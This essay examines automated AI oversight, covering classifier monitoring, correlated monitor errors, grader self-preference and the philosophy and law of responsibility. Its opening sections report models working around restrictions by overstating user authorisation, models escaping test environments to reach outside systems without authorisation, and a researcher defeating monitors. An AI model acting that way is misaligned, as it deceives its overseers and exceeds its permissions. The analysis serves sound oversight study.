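Once a model is in use, an AI overseer can either block an action before it happens or read the record later. Anthropic's "auto mode" takes the first approach. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, approves or stops the agent's actions, while other detectors look for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic tested auto mode with ten attacks on each of 110 browsing scenarios. Of the 1,100 attacks, 29 succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode on. This is a strong result, but the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, and new attacks designed for Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

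Other monitors read records of Claude's work inside the company. They found that in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, Fable 5.1 had worked around a restriction to finish a job, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Auto mode had blocked several of these actions. The monitors found no sabotage or long-running deception. The true rate of workarounds could be higher, because the figure counts only detected cases.

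Events in July 2026 gave some reason to think that monitoring had been missing incidents. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that on three occasions a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

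The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses these incidents to challenge Anthropic's argument that automated monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehaviour. By thezvi's account, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and nobody noticed until the OpenAI disclosure prompted a search. The objection is a good one, though it may show a problem with the monitoring's coverage more than its accuracy, since a monitor cannot flag activity it isn't set up to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents.

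There is less evidence about accuracy. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) first implied that testers had attacked the company's whole monitoring system, but a correction three days later stated that they had attacked only one key component. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that a METR researcher, playing the role of an AI agent inside Anthropic, defeated the monitors with modest effort. The report adds that this would be very hard for current models because the monitors also read their reasoning.

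AI is most useful where nobody would otherwise look. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had produced some 133 million exchanges, and reading them at two minutes each would take more than 2,000 people a full year. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clear misuse.

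This was clearly better than no review. But reading flagged transcripts cannot show how many dangerous ones Sonnet 5 missed. The original failure happened because the filters were switched off for eleven months and no other system raised an alarm, not because the filters were inaccurate.

### Meta's product reviews

Meta has also automated reviews of new products before launch. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Until then, human reviewers had done nearly all of this work for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision listing the risks an AI system has identified and the conditions the team must meet. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions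 and that people would still deal with new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, such as AI safety and risks to young people.

In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was laying off staff in its risk organisation, and that a senior executive had told them the company needed fewer people in some roles because of automated reviews. Meta said automation had made the results more accurate and reliable, but outsiders cannot test that claim without published error rates.

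Like the insurer's checker, the AI reviewer relies on someone else's description, in this case the product team's account of its own product. A team that has overlooked a risk will probably leave it out of the questionnaire, though an experienced human reviewer might have asked about it.

### What a monitor's error rates mean

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 break its rules. A monitor that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions would catch 90 violations, miss 10, and flag 9,999 harmless actions. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags would be real violations. At two minutes per flag, one person would need about 336 hours to review them all, or more than eight weeks of full-time work.

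The company might add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same violations. Let *V* be the number of violations, *m* the share that each monitor misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. When the first monitor misses a violation, the second misses it too with probability *m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*). The expected number that both miss is therefore

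*V* × [*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)].

With *V* = 100 and *m* = 0.1, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that the second monitor also misses | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 |

If the two monitors' misses are independent, the second monitor catches nine-tenths of the violations that the first misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it catches fewer than half of them, and at a correlation of 1 it catches none.

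A second monitor also adds false alarms. If the monitors' errors are independent, people who review everything that either monitor flags face about 20,000 flags and 667 hours of work. Reviewing only what both monitors flag reduces this to about 181 flags, of which 81 are real, and six hours of work, but 19 violations get through. However the company combines two such monitors, it has to choose between paying for more reviewers and accepting more misses.

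### Do models make the same mistakes?

The correlation between two real monitors is hard to measure, because nobody has a list of the violations that both of them missed. Researchers have instead compared models on exam questions with known answers, as in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025). Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the paper introduces a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The remainder partly reflects a tendency to choose the same wrong answers.

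In one study, AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study also found that the mistakes of more capable models tended to be more alike. If this trend continues, AI overseers will become less independent of the systems they oversee as people come to rely on them more.

Kim and colleagues found much the same when they compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially similar among models from the same developer, and also among large, accurate models from different developers. Choosing a second monitor from a different developer may therefore help less than one would hope.

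Neither study gives a value for *ρ*, because choosing the wrong option in an exam is different from overlooking a violation in an agent's work, and a monitor may have instructions or information that the agent lacks. But the studies make it unsafe to assume that *ρ* is close to 0. In the insurance example, even a checker that read the plumber's report itself might have misclassified the leak if it was built on a model similar to the claims agent's.

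One way to catch AI judges' errors is to use a panel of different judges and call in a person when they disagree. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, built such a system to check whether a chatbot's answers comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act. Four models judged 49 already annotated answers. They agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and no model was best on every kind of rule. Changing the order of the questions put to a judge lowered its agreement by as much as 25 percentage points. These models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges available. But even a panel of stronger judges would miss a mistake that all of them made, because the system calls in a person only when they disagree.

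### Do graders favour their own output?

An AI overseer might also grade work too leniently when it or a related model produced it. Anthropic tests for this by asking Claude to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, such as misleading answers or unauthorised actions. Claude sees the same transcript once with a note that Claude wrote it and once with a note that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards Claude, but the difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, which would change the verdict only in borderline cases.

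The test measures only the effect of the label. A grader can also favour a familiar style without being told who wrote the text, and other evidence suggests that this effect can be large. Dussert cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) with 2,245 profiles of job applicants in 24 occupations. AI evaluators favoured applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% depending on the model. The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026 that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

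Self-preference and shared errors need different remedies. Hiding the name of the model that wrote the text keeps the label from affecting the grade, and a grader from another developer may favor the style less. Neither step helps if both models treat the same false claim as true.

### Automating only where the rules are clear

Reliability also depends on the task, so an organisation could automate the decisions that AI handles well and leave the others to people. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tried to work out which decisions could be automated on Reddit, the discussion site where they work. They used more than 193,000 decisions by an AI model about whether to remove or approve a post. The work was done offline, so none of the decisions affected a real user.

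A second AI model audited each decision. It received the post, the rules of the site and the community, and the proposed decision. It then judged whether a rule clearly supported the decision, the rules were ambiguous but could reasonably support it, or no rule supported it. It also judged whether the opposite decision would have been defensible, which served as a measure of ambiguity.

O'Herlihy and Català then sorted 270 communities into three groups. In 165 of them, the auditor rated nearly 97% of decisions defensible and only 7% ambiguous. In 65, it rated about 92% defensible but 23% ambiguous, so the rules usually supported the AI's decision but often supported the opposite decision too. In the remaining 40, it rated fewer than 68% defensible. The researchers propose automating only where at least 90% of decisions are defensible and at most 15% are ambiguous. This would have automated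 78.6% of decisions while cutting their measure of risk by 64.9%.

Judging AI moderation by whether its decisions are defensible under the rules is sensible, but the evidence for this approach depends heavily on the auditor. In a random sample, the AI's decisions scored only 45.7% on a standard measure of agreement with human moderators, while the auditor judged 92.3% of them defensible. O'Herlihy and Català conclude that agreement is a poor measure, because moderators often rely on unwritten customs and because two opposite decisions can both be consistent with the rules. That probably explains part of the gap, but the auditor may also have been too lenient, since it only had to find a rule that could reasonably support a decision. Users whose posts are removed under an ambiguous rule may not be satisfied that the removal was defensible if keeping the post would have been defensible too.

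Communities can change which group they fall into by writing more detailed rules. When the auditor examined 37,286 decisions under more and less detailed versions of the same community's rules, the most detailed version reduced ambiguity by 10.8 percentage points. More precise rules would therefore allow more automation, although the researchers warn that very specific rules create loopholes and are hard to apply to new situations.

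Clear rules also protect less against mistakes in insurance than on Reddit. A Reddit moderator can usually see the whole post, so most of the difficulty is in interpreting the rule. In the burst pipe case, the rule was clear and the mistake was about the facts. An auditor that checks only whether a decision follows from the rules would miss that mistake.

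## Can moral responsibility be transferred to an AI overseer?

Future AI overseers may miss far fewer mistakes than present ones do. They might still be unable to take over responsibility for the mistakes that remain. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible.
2. Present AI systems are not moral agents.
3. A principal who hands over a task keeps the duty to see it done properly.

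If all three are true, responsibility for oversight stays with people or organisations, however much of the work they delegate.

Transferring something means giving it up so that someone else has it. Premises 1 and 2 imply that an AI overseer cannot receive responsibility, and premise 3 implies that the principal does not give it up. Either claim would rule out a transfer, but premise 3 is needed to show who is responsible. Without it, the insurer in the burst pipe case could agree that its checker is not responsible for the wrongful refusal, but claim that nobody else is either.

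### What does it take to be responsible?

Premise 1 is true almost by definition. The dispute is about which abilities a moral agent needs.

Some philosophers emphasise control in their accounts of responsibility. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without being responsible for it, so they usually require control that responds to reasons, meaning the agent would have acted differently if there had been a good reason to. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* adds that the agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on that judgment, and must have the information it needs to do so. AI overseers come closest to being responsible on this kind of account, because a checker built on a language model may well change its verdict when the plumber's report changes, or when someone points out that the customer has no heating.

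Others emphasise the ability to justify oneself. Suppose the customer asks why the insurer refused to pay, and learns that the claims agent gave "slow leak" a score of 0.93. The score explains how the refusal came about but doesn't justify it. A customer who wants a justification soon has to ask the insurer why it relied on a classification that nobody verified. A language model could write a paragraph defending the refusal, but *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and the philosophy of language, gives a reason to doubt that this would count as an answer. People who make claims take on commitments and keep track of one another's. An AI system's output enters this practice only as something for people to assess, so the model would not have broken a commitment if its paragraph were wrong.

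A third group, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, holds that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and guilt. This account gives AI overseers the weakest claim to responsibility. Véliz (2021) observes in *Moral zombies* that people wronged by an algorithm do not think of punishing it but seek redress from those who designed it, deployed it or were meant to supervise it. That may change as people talk to AI systems more, but a habit of getting angry with a chatbot would not make the anger fitting.

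For oversight, the ability to justify matters most, because the customer needs an explanation before anyone can decide whether blame is due.

### The case against AI moral agency

Véliz borrows the idea of zombies from the philosophy of mind, where they are imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity and break promises as people do, but would never feel sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, because nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. Without feelings, it could only treat values as items on a list, each with a numerical weight.

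Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble such zombies in the tasks they perform. They cannot act on moral reasons, so they follow stand-ins for those reasons. A system told not to make people cry would behave decently most of the time, but it would not vaccinate children until someone added an exception.

Part of this argument is out of date. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it. Users of today's language models regularly change the output by giving reasons, and nobody has to programme an exception for vaccinations. Véliz could reply that the model still does not *care* about the reasons, but the argument would then rest entirely on the claim that moral agency requires feeling.

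In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not responsible agents. In Keshet's account, a responsible agent must be able to make commitments and recognise its actions as its own, as a person does when they admit to breaking a promise. This requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it, and a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet argues that the same is true of language models. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then samples one. Sampling makes the output vary, but Keshet argues that random variation is not choice, and that models which write out their reasoning are only repeating the same process.

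Keshet's account of how a model samples tokens does not show that nothing like deliberation happens at a higher level, just as an account of how neurons fire does not show that people never deliberate. Keshet also describes training as predicting human text, with sampling applied only afterwards, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own sampled attempts. That leaves the comparison with the thermometer, and it is hard to see what test would show whether anything means something to a model.

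In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current systems have genuine agency, moral or otherwise, partly because people set the objectives these systems work within. If that is right, the insurer's checker cannot reject the goal of comparing settlements with policy, even if the policy is unjust.

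Other objections are practical. Bryson, in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), argues that nobody should ever present an AI system as responsible. Legal penalties deter people because losing money, status or liberty makes them suffer, and Bryson sees no way to build a system that such losses would deter in the same way. An AI system with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company", where dishonest owners could leave their obligations. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more people humanise these systems, the more easily their makers can dodge responsibility. Véliz adds that this would encourage reckless design.

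These are good reasons not to treat an AI overseer as responsible, but they do not show that it could not be responsible, because something can be true and still have bad consequences. Developers can also already change a model's behaviour through rewards and penalties in training, so AI systems can respond to incentives. But retraining a checker corrects a fault much as a repair does. The checker loses nothing that it could mind losing, and the insurer or its supplier pays for the work.

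### Mindless morality, shared roles and corporations

Semler (2025) gives the most direct reply to Véliz in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler argues that moral agency needs four abilities, none of which requires feeling: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding why something is wrong. For example, people understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they have no idea what its suffering is like. Semler also considers a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler doubts that its lack of feeling is enough to clear it of responsibility.

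Véliz's position is compatible with the octopus example because it requires only *some* experience of pleasure and pain, not every kind. Semler replies that anyone who holds this view must explain what that small amount of experience adds. This demand seems fair, and it makes Véliz's conclusion less secure. But Semler also says that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that building an artificial moral agent would be difficult. The reply therefore removes one argument for premise 2 but does not show that the premise is false.

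The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further in 2004, claiming that artificial agents can already be moral agents, in what they called a "mind-less morality". As Véliz reports their view, an agent is morally accountable for a good or evil if it is the source of it, but morally *responsible* only if it also has the right intentions. Véliz objects that one cannot identify a moral agent without being willing to judge it. Even without that objection, their view allows people to identify the insurer's checker as the source of the failure, and to correct it or switch it off, but not to transfer responsibility to it.

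Hannah Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in one everyday sense, because their behaviour can show the quality of their will. A checker that consistently gave customers' interests too little weight might be blameworthy in this sense. A customer who blamed it would be describing its faults accurately, but no one could make it explain itself or put things right.

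Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024) take a functionalist view in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour. On this view, people and machines can share responsibility, and an AI system takes on some of it along with a task. But Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues say that the system's share consists of the job of behaving well and the ability to improve, not blame, and that ultimate responsibility stays with the humans who build, deploy and regulate the system. Someone who accepts premise 3 could agree with nearly all of this and object only to the word "responsibility".

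The comparison with corporations is harder to dismiss. Many people think a company can deserve blame even though it has no feelings. List argues that a company is an agent distinct from its members, because social scientists cannot explain what it does without attributing beliefs and goals to it. If it also has procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on those judgments, such as an ethics committee with real power, it can be a moral agent. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet the same conditions. On this view, it does not matter that people built the system. Parents do much to shape their children, but they do not normally answer for what those children do as adults.

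The comparison shows that feeling and a human body are not obviously necessary for moral responsibility. But a company can respond to a moral complaint because some of its members understand it, and can pay compensation because it owns things, whereas the checker has no members or money. List grants part of this difference, noting that groups consist of people, while people are usually only among the causes of an AI system. List also treats AI moral agency as something engineers would have to achieve. The paper proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to another party.

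Premise 2 therefore looks right for now, mainly because nobody has shown that a current AI system holds a moral position steadily enough for others to rely on it. The claim that a moral agent must be conscious is a weaker reason, since nobody has proved it. In Dussert's experiment with small AI judges, changing the order of the questions changed the verdicts. People are inconsistent too, but a person can notice the inconsistency later and take responsibility for it.

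### Does the duty survive delegation?

Hiring a contractor looks like a counterexample to premise 3. If a homeowner carefully chooses a competent roofer, and the roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by, most people would blame the roofer. Similarly, under English law, a person who hires a truly independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's negligence, although an employer is liable for the wrongs of its employees.

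So premise 3 is false if it covers every task, but it is much more plausible where the principal already had a duty to protect a particular person. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), for example, the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for a contractor, so the council responsible for the school argued that it was not liable for any negligence by them. The court unanimously held that the council could be liable, and sent the case back to decide whether anyone had been negligent.

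Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, described what lawyers call a *non-delegable duty*. It arises from an existing relationship, such as that between a school and its pupils. The duty is personal to the defendant and requires them to protect a particular group of people from a particular kind of risk, not merely to avoid injuring them. The name is a little misleading, because the defendant may delegate the work and usually does. "But the duty itself remains the defendant's," Lord Sumption wrote.

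Two older cases that he cited bear on the usual excuse for automated oversight, that people could not do the checking themselves. In 1937 the House of Lords considered a mine owner's duty to provide a safe system of work. Lord Macmillan said that an owner without the technical skill must act through someone who has it, but that the obligation stays with the owner. In a 1942 hospital case, Lord Greene said that an organisation could not escape an obligation by pleading that it could never have performed it itself. By the same reasoning, an insurer that cannot review a million settlements by hand may have a good reason to use an AI overseer, but it must still answer for the settlements.

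The principal can still arrange for someone else to bear the cost. In an 1881 case about neighbouring land, Lord Blackburn said that a person with such a duty may get a contractor to promise to cover any losses (an indemnity), but stays liable to anyone the work injures. The software company might therefore have to reimburse the insurer, but the customer would still claim against the insurer.

Lawyers have begun to apply these rules to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how existing law deals with harm that nobody intended. It came out in July 2026 and is guidance, not binding law, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The law firm Mills & Reeve reports an example from the statement in which a hospital trust uses a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape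 liability to its patients by blaming the developer, though it may then seek a contribution from the developer.

Non-delegable duties may matter more as AI replaces staff. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that nobody can be liable for an AI system's wrongs as an employer is for an employee's, because an AI system is not a legal person. A customer can hold an insurer liable for the carelessness of a human reviewer who approves a wrongful refusal, but if an AI overseer approves it, the customer must show that the insurer broke a duty of its own. An insurer has a contract with its customers, and Lord Sumption noted that someone who contracts to do work is normally taken to promise that whoever does it will take care.

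A stranger is in a weaker position. If a company's AI agent breaks into the computers of a firm with which the company has no dealings, the two have no earlier relationship from which a personal duty could arise. English law also imposes non-delegable duties for exceptionally hazardous work, but Lord Sumption thought many of those cases rested on arbitrary distinctions. The firm may be left to argue that the company was careless in running the agent.

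The legal duty is also limited because it usually requires the principal to see that those who do the work take reasonable care, not to guarantee the result. If the insurer and the software company were both careful and the checker failed anyway, there may be no breach. Baum and colleagues think that moral answerability goes further, since it does not depend on fault. They follow the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who holds that what people must answer for depends on what they had a duty to guard against.

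Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose AI agent manages her correspondence. The agent declines so many meetings that one of her students is cut off from supervision. She did not foresee this and approved none of the refusals, but they think those facts do not settle whether she is responsible. The student can fairly ask whether the leader's instructions protected what a supervisor must protect, and whether she reviewed what the agent was doing. If nobody could have overseen the agent properly, she had a duty not to deploy it. This also answers the objection that premise 3 demands the impossible, because a principal who cannot supervise a system can usually still decline to use it.

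Military command gives similar support. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Commanders are not guilty of every crime their soldiers commit, but they cannot end their duty to supervise by giving an order or appointing someone else to watch. A commander who used an AI overseer to detect unlawful attacks would still have to find out whether it worked and act on its warnings.

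### What if a future AI system were a moral agent?

Soldiers are moral agents, and a soldier who commits a war crime is usually guilty of it, but the soldier's guilt does not reduce the commander's. Baum and colleagues say more generally that responsibility is "not a pie", meaning that a bigger share for one person does not leave less for the rest.

If an AI overseer became a moral agent, it could itself owe the customer an answer, and perhaps deserve blame. It might also be entitled to refuse work it judged wrong. Premise 2 would then be false, but premise 3 could still be true. If it were, the insurer would be as answerable as before, so responsibility would have spread to the overseer without being transferred from the insurer.

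People can sometimes transfer a whole duty. When a second lifeguard takes over at the end of a shift, the first can go home, because the second has taken on the role and everyone concerned can hold them to it. A lifeguard who goes home and leaves a camera running has left the pool unguarded. To relieve the insurer completely, an AI moral agent would have to take over the insurer's contracts, have the money to pay claims and be able to appear in court. It would then be the insurer rather than the insurer's overseer. Bryson's warning about shell companies would apply especially to any owner who proposed such a change.

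### Should moral judgment ever be delegated?

The argument so far allows an organisation to delegate any decision, provided that it answers for the result. Some writers think this allows too much. Jesús Torrecilla Pinero argues that moral judgment is essentially personal, so nobody can delegate it. In his view, AI may inform a person's deliberation, but if it replaces that deliberation, nobody has judged. His examples are risk scores in criminal justice and AI-guided decisions about health cover. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn defends a narrower limit, accepting that machines can be functional, though not full, moral agents, but arguing that nobody should leave decisions about life and death to them, even in war.

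This claim needs premises that the non-transfer argument does not. People often let others make moral judgments on their behalf. A patient may appoint a relative to decide about treatment, and the parties to a dispute may accept an arbitrator's view of what is fair. If moral judgment were personal in the sense that we each had to make our own, these arrangements would be wrong too. Torrecilla Pinero must therefore mean that the judgment has to come from *some* person. This view requires an explanation of what the affected person loses when no person makes the judgment.

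Some decisions may plausibly need a conscious judge. A defendant facing prison may be owed the attention of someone who understands what prison is like and could decide to show mercy. A machine's sentence would lack that attention, even if the sentence were correct and a minister answered for the machine. But Semler points out that anyone who objects that a robot judge lacks consciousness must also show why the particular decision needs a conscious judge. The case for one is weak when a checker compares a repair bill with a policy limit, since people already made the moral choices when they wrote the policy. It is stronger when an insurer decides whether to make an exception for a sick customer whose claim falls just outside the rules.

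Insisting on human judgment can also harm people. If an AI system wrongly refused half as many claims as human assessors did, a ban on delegation would leave more people without money they were owed. Some of them might reasonably prefer the machine. The stronger claim is therefore best understood as applying to certain decisions, each of which needs its own defence. It is not a general argument against AI oversight, much of which consists of looking for factual errors and broken rules.

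### Who answers for a chain of overseers?

Suppose after the burst pipe case the insurer buys a second AI overseer to check the first, and later a third to check the second. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues recommend a similar setup, with redundant AI monitors, regular automated audits and alerts to human operators, because AI systems act too fast for people to supervise directly.

The extra systems may catch more wrongful refusals, though fewer than the insurer hopes if they all share a blind spot. At some point another layer will cost more than it saves, and the insurer can reasonably stop. But adding layers does not gradually improve answerability. If the first overseer cannot owe the customer a justification, adding more of the same kind does not help, even if they check one another in a circle. The customer can get an answer only if the arrangement includes a party who is able to give one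 and has a duty to do so.

The insurer's directors can answer for the whole chain of AI systems without reading the last system's output, because they chose the overseers, can replace them or switch them off, and owe the customers a properly run claims service. An employee who approves whatever comes out of the chain may have none of that authority, and whether that employee can bear the responsibility is a separate question.

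Even when such a party exists, long chains make it hard in practice to establish who is responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that when AI agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility becomes diffuse across their owners, users and designers. It argues that today's agents lack the foundations of accountability, including a reliable way to establish who or what is acting. The insurer might blame the software company, which might in turn blame the supplier of its model. Under Lord Blackburn's rule, the customer can start with the insurer, which has to answer because it owed the duty and chose to rely on the others. The companies can argue among themselves about who pays in the end.

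## If the AI overseer cannot be responsible, is anyone?

Some philosophers think that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible. They accept that the people around the machine have duties, but they argue that responsibility requires control and foresight, and that a machine that learns can leave everyone without enough of either.

### The argument from control and foresight

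Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The operator learns from the manufacturer's instructions how the machine will behave, and so has control over it. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes during normal use, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

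This division works badly for a machine that keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. The lifts were not defective in the ordinary sense either, since learning by trial and error requires some errors. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

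Matthias considers the obvious remedy, having a person check the machine, for software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He rejects it because nobody would need the software if an expert were available to verify each diagnosis. An AI overseer can verify diagnoses wherever the software is used, which seems to avoid this problem, but it cannot take responsibility for them, which the pathologist was also supposed to do.

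In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) used a similar argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict the choices of a truly autonomous system. The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle but did not choose the target. Sparrow doesn't think the machine can be responsible either, because we would have to be able to punish it, and it cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

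Human approval would not fully solve the problem. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who makes the final decision to shoot but relies on an AI system to identify which aircraft are hostile. If the system is wrong, someone still has to answer for the information the pilot acted on. The claims manager in the burst pipe case relies on the checker in much the same way.

Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use weapons that make this impossible. He therefore treats a responsibility gap as a reason not to use a weapon, whereas companies might be tempted to treat such a gap as an excuse. Unlike Sparrow, Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find some way to deal with the gap.

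### Is there a gap in the burst pipe case?

By Sparrow's own standard, there is probably no responsibility gap here. He compares the weapons of his day to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will land off target and is responsible if it does. The gap appears only when a machine chooses its targets in some fuller sense. The insurer's claims agent misread a plumber's report while doing the job it was given, which seems more like a stray shell than a child soldier's decision.

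The insurer could also have predicted that there would be some refusals like this one, even though nobody there could have predicted this particular case. Matthias thinks such knowledge is of little use. He says that knowing 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible for them.

This conclusion seems hasty. Suppose tests show that the checker misses one wrongful refusal in ten, and that the claims agent makes a hundred wrongful refusals a year. The directors should then expect about ten customers a year to go without money they are owed. They can't know which ten, but they can sample unflagged refusals and make appeals easy. Knowing the error rate gives them some control over how many people the system harms and how quickly those people get help.

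But the directors are not to blame just because they foresaw some errors. Imagine a *careful insurer* that tests its checker thoroughly, samples unflagged refusals every month, investigates complaints and makes fewer mistakes than any team of human assessors would. If one wrongful refusal still gets through and the customer falls ill, it is hard to find anyone at fault. A good AI overseer will make such cases a larger share of the remaining harm, because it is a precaution, and the more precautions an organisation takes, the harder it is to blame anyone for the harm that still occurs. The same is true of other precautions, such as smoke alarms, so harm without fault is not unique to AI.

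### Four kinds of gap

Whether the careful insurer's customer faces a responsibility gap depends on what the customer lacks. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), divide the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

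A *culpability gap* exists when something bad happens and nobody deserves blame or punishment for it. The careful insurer's customer faces one, but the original insurer's customer probably doesn't, because that insurer sent out refusals without human review and had no other way of catching the checker's mistakes.

A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain, to themselves or to others, what they have done through a machine. A claims manager who phones the customer can say that the claims agent classed the damage as a slow leak and that the checker did not flag this, but not why either happened. Adding an AI overseer widens the gap, since the manager now has two outputs to explain instead of one. Someone at the software company could narrow it by testing the checker on deliberately misclassified claims. If the checker flagged none of them, the insurer could give the customer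 quite a good explanation, even if nobody can trace the calculations inside either model.

The *public accountability gap* concerns public bodies that owe explanations to citizens. A private insurer is involved through its regulator. Suppose the regulator also uses an AI system to read insurers' logs, and for three years the system finds nothing wrong with this insurer. When a parliamentary committee asks why the regulator did not act, officials can say only that their system reported no problem. The company and the regulator have both done some oversight, but neither can account for it.

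An *active responsibility gap* can exist before any harm occurs. It arises when the people who build or use a system do not know they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The developers of the claims agent might tolerate some misclassifications because a checker comes next. The developers of the checker might assume that the claims agent has the facts right, and the manager might assume that a refusal is sound if the checker did not flag it. Nobody would then verify the classification. This may be the most serious gap for automated oversight, because having an overseer gives everyone else a reason to be less careful. It is also the easiest for an organisation to prevent, by giving a named person the job of finding out what the checker does not check.

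Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a new technical or legal tool could close all four gaps. They recommend designing the whole arrangement, including the people in it, for "meaningful human control". According to Baum and colleagues, one condition of such control is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it. The original insurer fails this condition if nobody there knew that the checker relied on the classification without verifying it.

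### Reasons to deny the gap

Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that a responsibility gap exists only when nobody is responsible and somebody ought to be. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this is not a gap because nobody ought to be. A critic can therefore deny that there is a gap by arguing either that someone is responsible or that it does not matter if no one is.

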